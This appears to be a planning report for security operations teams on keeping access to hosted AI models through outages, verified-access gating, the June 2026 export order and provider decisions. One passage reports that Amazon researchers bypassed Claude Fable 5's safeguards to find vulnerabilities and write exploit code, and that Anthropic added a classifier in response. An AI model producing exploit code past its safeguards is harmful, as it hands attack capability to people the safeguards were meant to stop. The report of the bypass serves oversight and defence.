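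OpenAI set another deadline soon afterward for individual users, who would lose Daybreak unless they had a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key by October 1. A user who loses every way of signing in needs a saved recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours to complete the recovery, a long time during an intrusion.

### The case for gating, and who gets left out

Identity checks help providers distinguish defenders from attackers who send the same requests, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its program in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The checks also let a provider release a capability to some defenders before it trusts its safeguards enough for a general release. Flynn argues that early access gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools.

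Providers have good reasons to keep monitoring customers after approving them. An approved account is valuable to a thief, and a company in the middle of an intrusion is more likely than most to have had its passwords stolen. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting static or long-lived keys from them. These rules are inconvenient, but they make a stolen key much less useful.

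The objection to verified-access programs is that a few companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this selective access as a new center of power in the industry. OpenAI's Fouad Matin rejected that role in April, when the company released a more permissive model to vetted users. He told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026), but any program with an approval process does some of this.

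Anthropic acknowledged in June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The October changes address much of this complaint for small teams and maintainers, who can now apply for a Mythos model directly. OpenAI still excludes individuals from Daybreak Red, so they can't get reduced refusals on its newest models. It offers subsidized access to nonprofits, maintainers and critical infrastructure, but an application guarantees neither model access nor a timeline, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

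Small organizations also have less capacity to meet the programs' conditions. A volunteer project may struggle to replace its API keys with short-lived credentials that its software requests each time it connects, whereas a large bank has staff who can do this.

Foreign defenders have the strongest complaint, because better paperwork may not help them. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, among its reasons for refusal, the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but a hospital in an excluded country has the same need to investigate a break-in as one in an eligible country.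 None of the three companies appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or where they are, so outsiders cannot measure the problem.

### What to arrange before an incident

A team should apply for verified access now, to more than one provider if it can, and from the accounts its responders will use. Anthropic treats a Claude account and a Claude Console account as separate organizations, and approval for one does not cover the other. The team's own approval probably won't extend to a product it has bought, so it should ask the vendors of its security products whether their approvals cover work for customers. It should ask its outside incident response firm the same question.

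After approval, an administrator should switch the access on, and an analyst should rerun the team's refusal test from the network the team would use in an emergency. For OpenAI, the test should confirm that the chosen model has reduced refusals at the team's tier. A Blue customer may do better with GPT-6 Sol than with a newer model that refuses the work.

The team should give every analyst a separate identifier in its API traffic, and automated agents their own, so that if OpenAI suspends one, the rest have a better chance of continuing. Two administrators should be able to change the settings, each user should keep a spare security key, and any list of permitted addresses should already include the backup network's address.

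Drafting the appeal in advance is worthwhile. OpenAI asks for the organization and project IDs, the model, the exact error, the request ID, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. A September approval email from Anthropic (2026) includes a form for reporting mistaken blocks. Responders should know where both forms are and who will send them, so that nobody has to interrupt the investigation to find out.

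Someone should also check the terms every month. Anthropic's December 15 change will break any Defense Access tool that still uses an API key, and OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027. Under the incident plan, responders should start the fallback model as soon as access fails and file the appeal while that model is running.

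## How can a government order or a provider's decision end access?

A security team can pass every identity check and still lose access to a model if a government orders the provider to withdraw it or the provider stops offering it. Appeals rarely help in these cases because support staff can reverse a mistaken account suspension but can't overrule an export order.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

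At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The requirement covered access by foreigners living in the United States and by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

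The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone that evening. All its other models stayed available, as the company promised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A security operations center that had made Fable its main model lost it without notice at the start of a weekend.

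### Why the government acted, and what Anthropic disputed

The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny a similar report when a House committee asked him about it in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

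In the letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The two reasons are compatible if a bypass would let a foreign military use the model's full hacking ability, but they don't explain why the order also covered a Canadian hospital.

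Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In follow-up tests described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, a Chinese military user could already have gotten anything the technique provided from a Chinese model.

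Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government may also have worried more about a future bypass than about this one, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find a much broader one eventually. But Kessler gave the committee no technical details. He said that assessing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce Department body. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

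Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law with clear and transparent rules. Snyk's *When a Government Pulls an AI Model* (2026), an analysis from a security vendor, records the criticism that Anthropic had asked for government authority over AI and then objected when the government used some of that authority.

### How access came back

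Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, but customers did not all regain access together.

| Who | Model | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | Mythos 5 | From June 26, when the government approved it |
| Users of Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, worldwide | Fable 5 | July 1 |
| Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Fable 5 | Soon after July 1 |
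| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion with the government on June 30 |

The count of companies and agencies comes from *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic says the organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the government gave some defenders priority. All the organizations were American, but the exemption also covered their foreign employees. A SOC that reaches Claude through a cloud company, or through a security product that relies on one, will probably wait longer than a direct customer.

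To restore access to its models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which can disrupt defenders' work. Fable was therefore stricter when it returned in July than before access ended in June, so a team needed to repeat its refusal test before moving work back from its fallback model.

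### What defenders lost

No defender appears to have published measurements of what it lost in the June withdrawal. Snyk describes developers who were alarmed about reliability and saw the withdrawal as a reason to use models they could run themselves, but it gives no example of a security operations center that missed an attack as a result.

The best-documented complaint came from outside the security field. Legion LegalTech, a US startup with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The company said that every day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The claim deserves some skepticism because it comes from a lawsuit over a model that had been on sale for three days.

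Defenders probably lost little. Few teams could have rebuilt their work around Fable in three days, and its filters already blocked much of what they wanted. Glasswing partners lost a better tool, but they should still have had the older Mythos Preview under Anthropic's promise about its other models. The June case shows how fast an order can remove a model, but it is weak evidence of how much damage that can do. An order against a model that thousands of SOCs had used for a year would do far more harm.

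Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to find every tool that could call the two models, including products that automatically switch to a provider's newest model. It also advised them to record when access stopped and what replaced it, and to check that contracts and data rules allowed the replacement. A SOC without a list of its AI-dependent tools would have to make one during the disruption.

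Providers now check the identity of more customers, partly for their verified-access programs. If a provider could sort users by nationality, it might respond differently to the next order, keeping Americans connected and cutting off everyone else. A US team with foreign analysts would then have to work out right away which of its members could still use the model.

### Could the government do it again?

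The June letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license to export something that previously didn't require one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June letter was new in that it restricted every foreigner in the world.

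These letters can go out quickly because, according to what Kessler told the committee, they do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary license application does. Commerce had also relied on a law about emerging technologies with its own process for consultation and public notice. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

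The main legal dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

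US rules can treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule doesn't fit a hosted model, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code.

The government's best reply is probably that a rival with access could copy the model by distillation. But the same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code isn't an export despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make every chat an export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead treating an individual answer as controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted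 the models and did not mention particular answers.

The government seems to have the weaker case, but no court ruled on it. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). For planning, the timing matters more than the legal answer, because a defender can lose a model for weeks under an order that a court would have struck down. Anthropic complied within hours, Legion sued eleven days later, and the order ended before any ruling.

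Kessler strongly implied that BIS would consider doing it again. He told the committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the procedure in a June 2 executive order. The order lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models for the government and first released them to a small group of partners. If other developers do the same, more disputes should happen before release. That is much better for defenders, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model.

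A newer rule could affect defenders who rent hardware. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule doesn't directly restrict hosted models, but a subsidiary of a Chinese company that planned to run an open-weight model in a rented data center could lose access to the data center too.

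### Sanctions, purchasing bans and other orders

Sanctions usually target a customer rather than a model. They forbid companies from dealing with a named person, organization or country. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review. A sanctioned defender could lose its email, files and AI model at the same time if it buys them all from one cloud company.

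In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Reuters reported that Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara went to court in Delhi, complaining that it had paid for its licenses in full. Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The sanctions were still in force, so the law may never have required such a complete cutoff. Microsoft, like Anthropic in June, acted in haste and cut off more than the order clearly covered.

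The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had canceled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection." Both accounts can be true if Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. If a small response team's only administrator were disconnected, the effect could be nearly as bad as losing the whole service.

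Both cases involved ordinary office software, not an AI model, but they are relevant because the same cloud companies now sell hosted models, often on the same account.

A purchasing ban stops only certain customers from using a provider. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied that label to a US company. The Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A defense contractor's SOC would have had to switch models, but a hospital's SOC could have kept using Anthropic's.

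Courts have since disagreed about the government's actions, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the two rulings concern different laws, Anthropic's win in California did not free contractors from the Pentagon's designation.

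The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every provider of a hosted model has that ability, so a government could make the same argument against any of them. A defense contractor that replaces Claude with another hosted model solves its immediate problem but could lose access again for the same reason.

Regulators and courts can also interrupt access. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted. The service stayed up, but a defender who had promised clients quick deletion might have had to stop using it. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with a zero-data-retention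 agreement.

### When the provider makes the decision

Providers also choose whom to serve. OpenAI began blocking developer traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A European utility could therefore lose access to Claude if a firm from one of those regions bought a majority stake in it, even if its servers stayed where they were. The utility's security team should ask about AI access while the deal is being negotiated.

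Competition between companies can also end access. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, said Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf at the time. The cut disrupted Windsurf's customers, even though they had no dispute with Anthropic. A SOC that uses a vendor's AI product could be disrupted in the same way if the vendor loses access to the underlying model.

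Model retirement is the easiest loss to prepare for. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Chat apps are less predictable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed older models from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after they protested. A SOC should therefore build its procedures on a dated model version in the API rather than on whichever model an app offers.

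The replacement still needs testing. It may refuse different requests or sort alerts differently, and a prompt that an analyst spent months refining may work badly with it. Sixty days is enough time for testing if someone starts when the notice arrives.

Price and quota changes can end a team's access to a model that the provider still offers. When Fable returned, Anthropic let many subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and planned to charge separately after that, though it later extended the offer by a few days. If a team normally uses 10% of its weekly allowance and an intrusion multiplies its use by ten, it would reach a 50% cap on the fourth day. A simple solution is to arrange beforehand for an administrator to be able to approve extra spending at night.

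Insolvency is rarer, and probably a greater danger with small security vendors than with the largest AI companies. NetSPI's *When Your AI Provider Goes Bankrupt* warns that a failing company often cuts security staff first and that a bankruptcy court may let it sell customer data to pay creditors. It advises treating a vendor in serious financial trouble as if an attacker had already broken in, and immediately revoking its access to the customer's systems. NetSPI sells security services and doesn't estimate how often AI vendors fail. Its advice would be excessive for a vendor that only receives harmless text, but it is still sound for any vendor that holds passwords or can act inside a network, because whoever buys the company's servers might inherit those connections.

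### What a contract can and cannot do

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint as claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. That right did not keep the model available for even an hour. A provider will not break export law to honor a customer agreement, and standard terms usually excuse it from providing access in such cases.

Contracts are more useful against decisions that the provider makes for itself.

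| Contract term | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before retirement | Planned retirements | Emergency orders and insolvency |
| A fixed model version, with no automatic upgrades | Sudden changes in how the model behaves | Once the provider withdraws that version |
| Reserved capacity and an agreed emergency price | Quotas and price rises during an incident | When the model is gone |
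| A security vendor's duty to support a second provider's model | Loss of one model or provider | An order that covers both |
| Prompt notice of government orders, where legal | Orders with a delayed start | Secret orders and same-day orders |
| The right to export data, prompts and logs at any time | Planned moves to another provider | After the service has gone dark |
| A refund and the right to cancel | Paying for a replacement | Restoring access |
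| A promise to challenge an order in court | Long disputes | The first days or weeks |

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. A large ministry may value that promise, but a security operations center in the middle of an intrusion can't wait for a court to rule, and smaller customers are unlikely to get such a clause.

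A provider's bankruptcy weakens even good contract terms. US law generally lets a customer keep using licensed software that it already holds, but it does not force a bankrupt company to keep its servers running. A copy of the vendor's software, held by a third party for release if the vendor fails, could therefore protect the customer better than a promise of continued service. The copy is useful only if the customer has the hardware and skill to run it, and if the product doesn't depend on someone else's hosted model.

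Most teams should bargain hardest for a contract term that requires the vendor to support a second model. Notice and refunds are easier to get, but they would have left the SOC without a model on a night like June 12. The vendor should have to show that the switch to the second model works, and the team should know who can order it without waiting for the vendor's approval.

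## How often do hosted models go down, and do they fail together?

Government orders against a model are rare, but technical outages happen every month. Most last an hour or two. The usual protection is failover, switching work from a failed service to another. It works well unless both services fail together.

### What the providers report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the share of time that each of their services was up over roughly the previous 90 days. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* recorded the figures for September 4, 2026. Older figures from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) show how much these percentages can change within a year.

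| Service | Earlier figure | 90 days to September 4, 2026 | Downtime implied by the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 99.17% (to June 10) | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude.ai, the chat app | 98.82% (to June 10) | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% (December to March) | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% (December to March) | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |

The API rows matter for automated tools, and the chat rows for analysts who type questions into an app. OpenAI's API looks much more reliable than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's own incident reports cast doubt on its 99.94% uptime figure. According to OpenAI, some API users had errors or delays over a period of 6 hours and 42 minutes on July 23, which is about five times the downtime that figure implies for the whole 90 days. Codex's uptime was listed as 100% on September 4, the day after an outage that affected four of its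 components.

Averaging is part of the explanation. OpenAI notes that it combines all customer tiers, models and error types, so one customer's experience may differ. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes.

Chu's team applied the same weighting to Anthropic's API, which had 25 outages between July 2023 and August 2024, all of them partial. The outages lasted 1,675 minutes in total but counted as 502 after weighting. A customer affected for the full length of every outage would have lost service for more than three times the weighted total. A SOC should therefore log its own failed requests and use the published percentages only for rough comparisons.

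### How long outages last, and why they happen

In Chu's data, outages of OpenAI's API from February 2021 to August 2024 averaged 76 minutes, and those of Anthropic's API averaged 67. Recent outages seem to be about as long. IsDown (2026), an independent tracker, counted 34 OpenAI incidents in the 90 days to late November 2026, with a median length of 98 minutes. It classed all of them as minor, but two in mid-November lasted much longer, one for about a day and the other for about two.

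The number of outages varies a lot from month to month. Anthropic logged trouble with some part of Claude every day from August 12 to August 20. In November, it logged nothing from the 3rd to the 7th, then errors lasting 14 minutes on the 8th and four minutes on the 10th.

The table below lists some of the larger outages of 2026. Most entries come from the two companies' own records. The March 11 entry comes from *Incident History* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log, and the last from IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

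| Date | Service | Length | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | OpenAI API | 30 minutes | An internal scheduler ran a large batch of queued jobs at once |
| March 11 | Claude.ai and sign-ins | 2 hours 54 minutes | A database slowed down after routine maintenance |
| June 2 | OpenAI API, ChatGPT, Codex | 2 hours 15 minutes | A configuration change overloaded shared internal systems |
| July 23 | OpenAI API, ChatGPT, Codex | 6 hours 42 minutes, with a partial recovery | A supplier's network maintenance went wrong |
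| July 25 | OpenAI API, ChatGPT, Codex | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes | An incompatible configuration update |
| August 14–15 | Claude | 4 hours 11 minutes | None |
| August 24 | Most Claude models | 2 hours 46 minutes | None |
| November 23 | Most Claude models | 1 hour 18 minutes | None |

Maintenance or a configuration change started four of the five outages with a published cause. Fast-growing services do both all the time, so more outages like these are likely.

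An app can fail while the model behind it keeps working. On March 11 people could not use Claude.ai properly, but the API was unaffected. In November 2025 a networking supplier's error blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but OpenAI reported that API traffic stayed normal. A SOC whose analysts rely on a chat app could set up a simple internal chat page that uses the API. Analysts with such a page could have kept working through both outages.

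Connected services can fail too. On November 12 and 13, a Microsoft 365 failure disrupted Claude's mail and calendar tools for almost 25 hours. An analyst could still have asked Claude about a phishing email, but could not have relied on it to search the company's mailboxes for other copies. During a separate problem on the 13th, some scheduled Claude tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. A SOC that schedules log reviews this way needs an alert when a result doesn't arrive.

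### What two studies of Microsoft's incidents add

Status pages rarely explain what broke, but Microsoft has let researchers study its internal records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers. Timeouts and exhausted resources caused most of those. Another 20% were infrastructure failures, such as faulty machines, and 16% were errors in how engineers had configured a model.

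About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address where a particular deployed model receives requests. During such an incident, a different model or region from the same provider will often still work.

In April 2025, the slowest quarter of the incidents took about 32 hours or more to mitigate. In May, the slowest quarter took about 49 hours or more. These times are not directly comparable with the outages in the table, since an incident can stay open while most requests succeed, but they show that a team should not assume every problem will be over in two hours.

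*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer and earlier period at Microsoft, from June 2020 to February 2024. Incidents in generative AI services took 72% longer to mitigate on average than those in other cloud services. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so both gaps may have narrowed since.

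Of the severe incidents that Chen's team examined in detail, 14.5% produced bad output instead of an error. In some of these, the content filter malfunctioned and blocked valid requests. A defender would see what looked like an ordinary refusal and might waste time rewording the question. If a model refuses routine requests that it answered yesterday, the cause may be a fault at the provider.

### September 3, 2026

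On Thursday, September 3, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another. Grok is made by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | 2 hours 50 minutes | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
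| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 hours 12 minutes | "A routing error" |

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says Claude's problems began at 13:23, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives a recovery time for OpenAI that is 40 minutes earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 had also failed from 12:37 to 12:56. Ticong (2026) aligned the companies' records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes.

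Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints, received about 500 for Gemini and more than 35,000 for ChatGPT.

Much of the coverage blamed a failure in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's public incident history lists no incident that day in the region people named, and Amazon and Google reported no cloud outage either. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many large websites, told ITPro that its services were "operating normally" and that any report otherwise was wrong.

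The best lead on whether hosted models fail together is Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. In its apology for the Grok outage, SpaceX also apologized to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic is one of its partners. ITPro reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1. Claude and Grok come from separate companies, but both may depend on the same site's power, cooling or network connections. A SOC that used Claude and kept Grok as its fallback could lose both to one electrical fault.

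This would explain why the two services failed within minutes of each other, but neither company has confirmed it. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines in the area, and SpaceX did not say which ones failed. Anthropic also rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would remove only part of its capacity, though the remaining machines could become overloaded.

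OpenAI's part in the episode is harder to explain. Some people suggested that Claude and Grok users overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. This is possible but seems unlikely, since ChatGPT has around 900 million weekly users and the other two services are smaller. A sudden influx may have affected Codex more, because many programmers use Claude. OpenAI gives no cause in its public incident record, and the "routing error" its spokesperson described could have resulted from an influx of users or been an unrelated mistake.

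Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. OpenAI logged 19 incidents in August. At that rate, there is about a 7% chance that one would begin during any given Claude outage of 2 hours 50 minutes. Claude had several outages of at least two hours that month, so some overlap should happen every few months even if the services share nothing, though one this large would be rarer.

Anthropic listed its API among the affected services, but OpenAI listed only ChatGPT and Codex. A SOC's automated tools may have kept working if they could switch from Claude to OpenAI's API, while analysts who relied on the Claude and ChatGPT apps lost both.

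### What a shared cause does to the odds

Correlated failures happen when a shared cause takes down several services together. In an illustrative calculation, even a small amount of correlation removes much of the benefit of a second provider.

A service that is up 99.5% of the time is down for 0.5% of the roughly 730 hours in a month, or about 3.7 hours. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or about one minute a month.

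Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that takes down both. That accounts for about 22 minutes a month. The rest of their downtime still overlaps by chance for about a minute, so they are down together for about 23 minutes in total. If *d* is each service's downtime and *s* is the shared fraction, their joint downtime is:

*sd* + [(1 − *s*)*d*]²

The first term dominates unless *s* is tiny. Even if only 1% of the downtime has a shared cause, joint downtime is about three times what it would be if the services were independent.

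Whether providers share dependencies matters more than how many providers a team has. A third provider that depends on the same supplier would still leave the team with no model for about 22 minutes a month, while an equally reliable one that shared no causes of failure with the others would cut that to a few seconds.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the value of *s*. Two independent services, each available 99.5% of the time, would take about seven years to accumulate as much joint downtime as the 93 minutes in September. But one event is not enough to estimate a rate, and many requests still succeeded during those 93 minutes. Unrelated outages also overlap more often than the simple formula predicts if they tend to happen at the same times of the week. Chu's team found strong weekly patterns in failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

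Failures at shared suppliers have disrupted AI services before. An Ookla analysis, described in ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), connects disruptions of AI platforms to an Amazon cloud failure on October 20, 2025, and a Microsoft cloud failure nine days later. On August 28, 2026, Anthropic blamed a problem with two Claude products on "an upstream cloud provider".

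A team choosing a second provider should ask both companies which clouds and data centers handle its requests, though they may not answer fully and the arrangements can change. Claude and Gemini could both go down in the same outage because Anthropic also uses Google's computers, even though Gemini stayed up on September 3. A model on the team's own machines avoids these shared suppliers but has other problems.

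### How failover works

To switch providers when one fails, a team usually installs a gateway, a program that sits between its tools and the models. The gateway has to detect the failure and send requests to a second provider's model, and that model has to give usable answers.

A provider's status page is too slow a way to notice an outage. Anthropic's first entry for the Claude outage of August 14 appeared almost four hours after the outage began and 14 minutes before it ended. Earlier that day, a certificate problem had made the status page hard to reach for about three hours.

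The gateway should instead run its own health check by sending the model a short question with a known answer, perhaps once a minute. It can switch after three failures in a row, since switching after a single slow reply would cause many needless switches. The check should use the same model and account as the real work and verify the answer as well as the success code.

Some faults get past even that check. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes one in which a gateway lost parts of a conversation while every request reported success. The model still gave fluent answers, but from an incomplete history. In an investigation, its answers might not reflect that the team had already ruled out a particular machine. A longer test, in which the tester mentions a fact early and asks for it several messages later, would be more likely to catch this.

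When a hosted model goes down, the easiest alternative is often another model from the same provider. During the main Claude outage on September 3, Anthropic listed Mythos, Fable and Opus as affected but not Sonnet or Haiku, so a smaller Claude model may have kept working. The next option is to reach the same model through a different cloud company, which needs little new testing. Neither option is enough on its own, because the November 23 outage affected models from Haiku to Mythos, and a government order could remove a model from every cloud at once.

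The gateway also has to interpret errors correctly. Code 429 normally means a customer has sent too many requests, so software waits and tries again. During OpenAI's June 2 outage, Codex returned that code to customers who had not exceeded any limit. A gateway should therefore switch providers after a few such errors, even if the team appears to be within its quota. The gateway also needs a backup, because the team may lose every model behind it if the gateway fails.

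When a gateway switches to a second model during an investigation, that model has only the history the gateway sends it. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this with 150 short conversations, each run five times. The user stated a fact at the start, such as a passcode, and asked for it at the end, just as the first provider failed. The second model returned the fact in 744 of 750 runs when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and in none when it forwarded only the last message.

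The zero is less informative than it looks. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells a gateway, present forwarding only the last message as standard practice. But they also describe two popular gateways as resending the identical request, which normally includes the history. The history is mainly at risk in tools that leave it on the provider's servers and send only new messages, so a SOC should keep its own copy of each investigation.

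A gateway that stores conversation histories must also keep them separate. In an early version of the test, 100 simultaneous conversations got mixed up, and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%. For a firm that monitors several clients, the same mistake could put one client's data into another's investigation.

A backup model needs the same testing as a replacement for a retired one, including a check of its output format, because a change in format can break the program that reads the answers. A team can run 50 old alerts through its main and backup models with its usual instructions and compare the results. Each model may need separate instructions. The team also needs permission to send the backup the same data and, if it relies on verified-access approval for the main model, a separate approval for the backup.

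Ticong recommends testing a workflow by removing its main model for a while. Staff should be able to finish the same task without requesting access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for an engineer. The drill can also reveal that only one person is able to change the gateway, which is a problem if the model fails while that person is asleep.

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and a rarely used backup account may have a low limit. In tests, Pandey and Singh sent 100 conversations to a free Gemini account that accepted 15 requests a minute. The rejected requests were all retried together after exactly two seconds, at up to 3,000 a minute, which made the fallback unusable.

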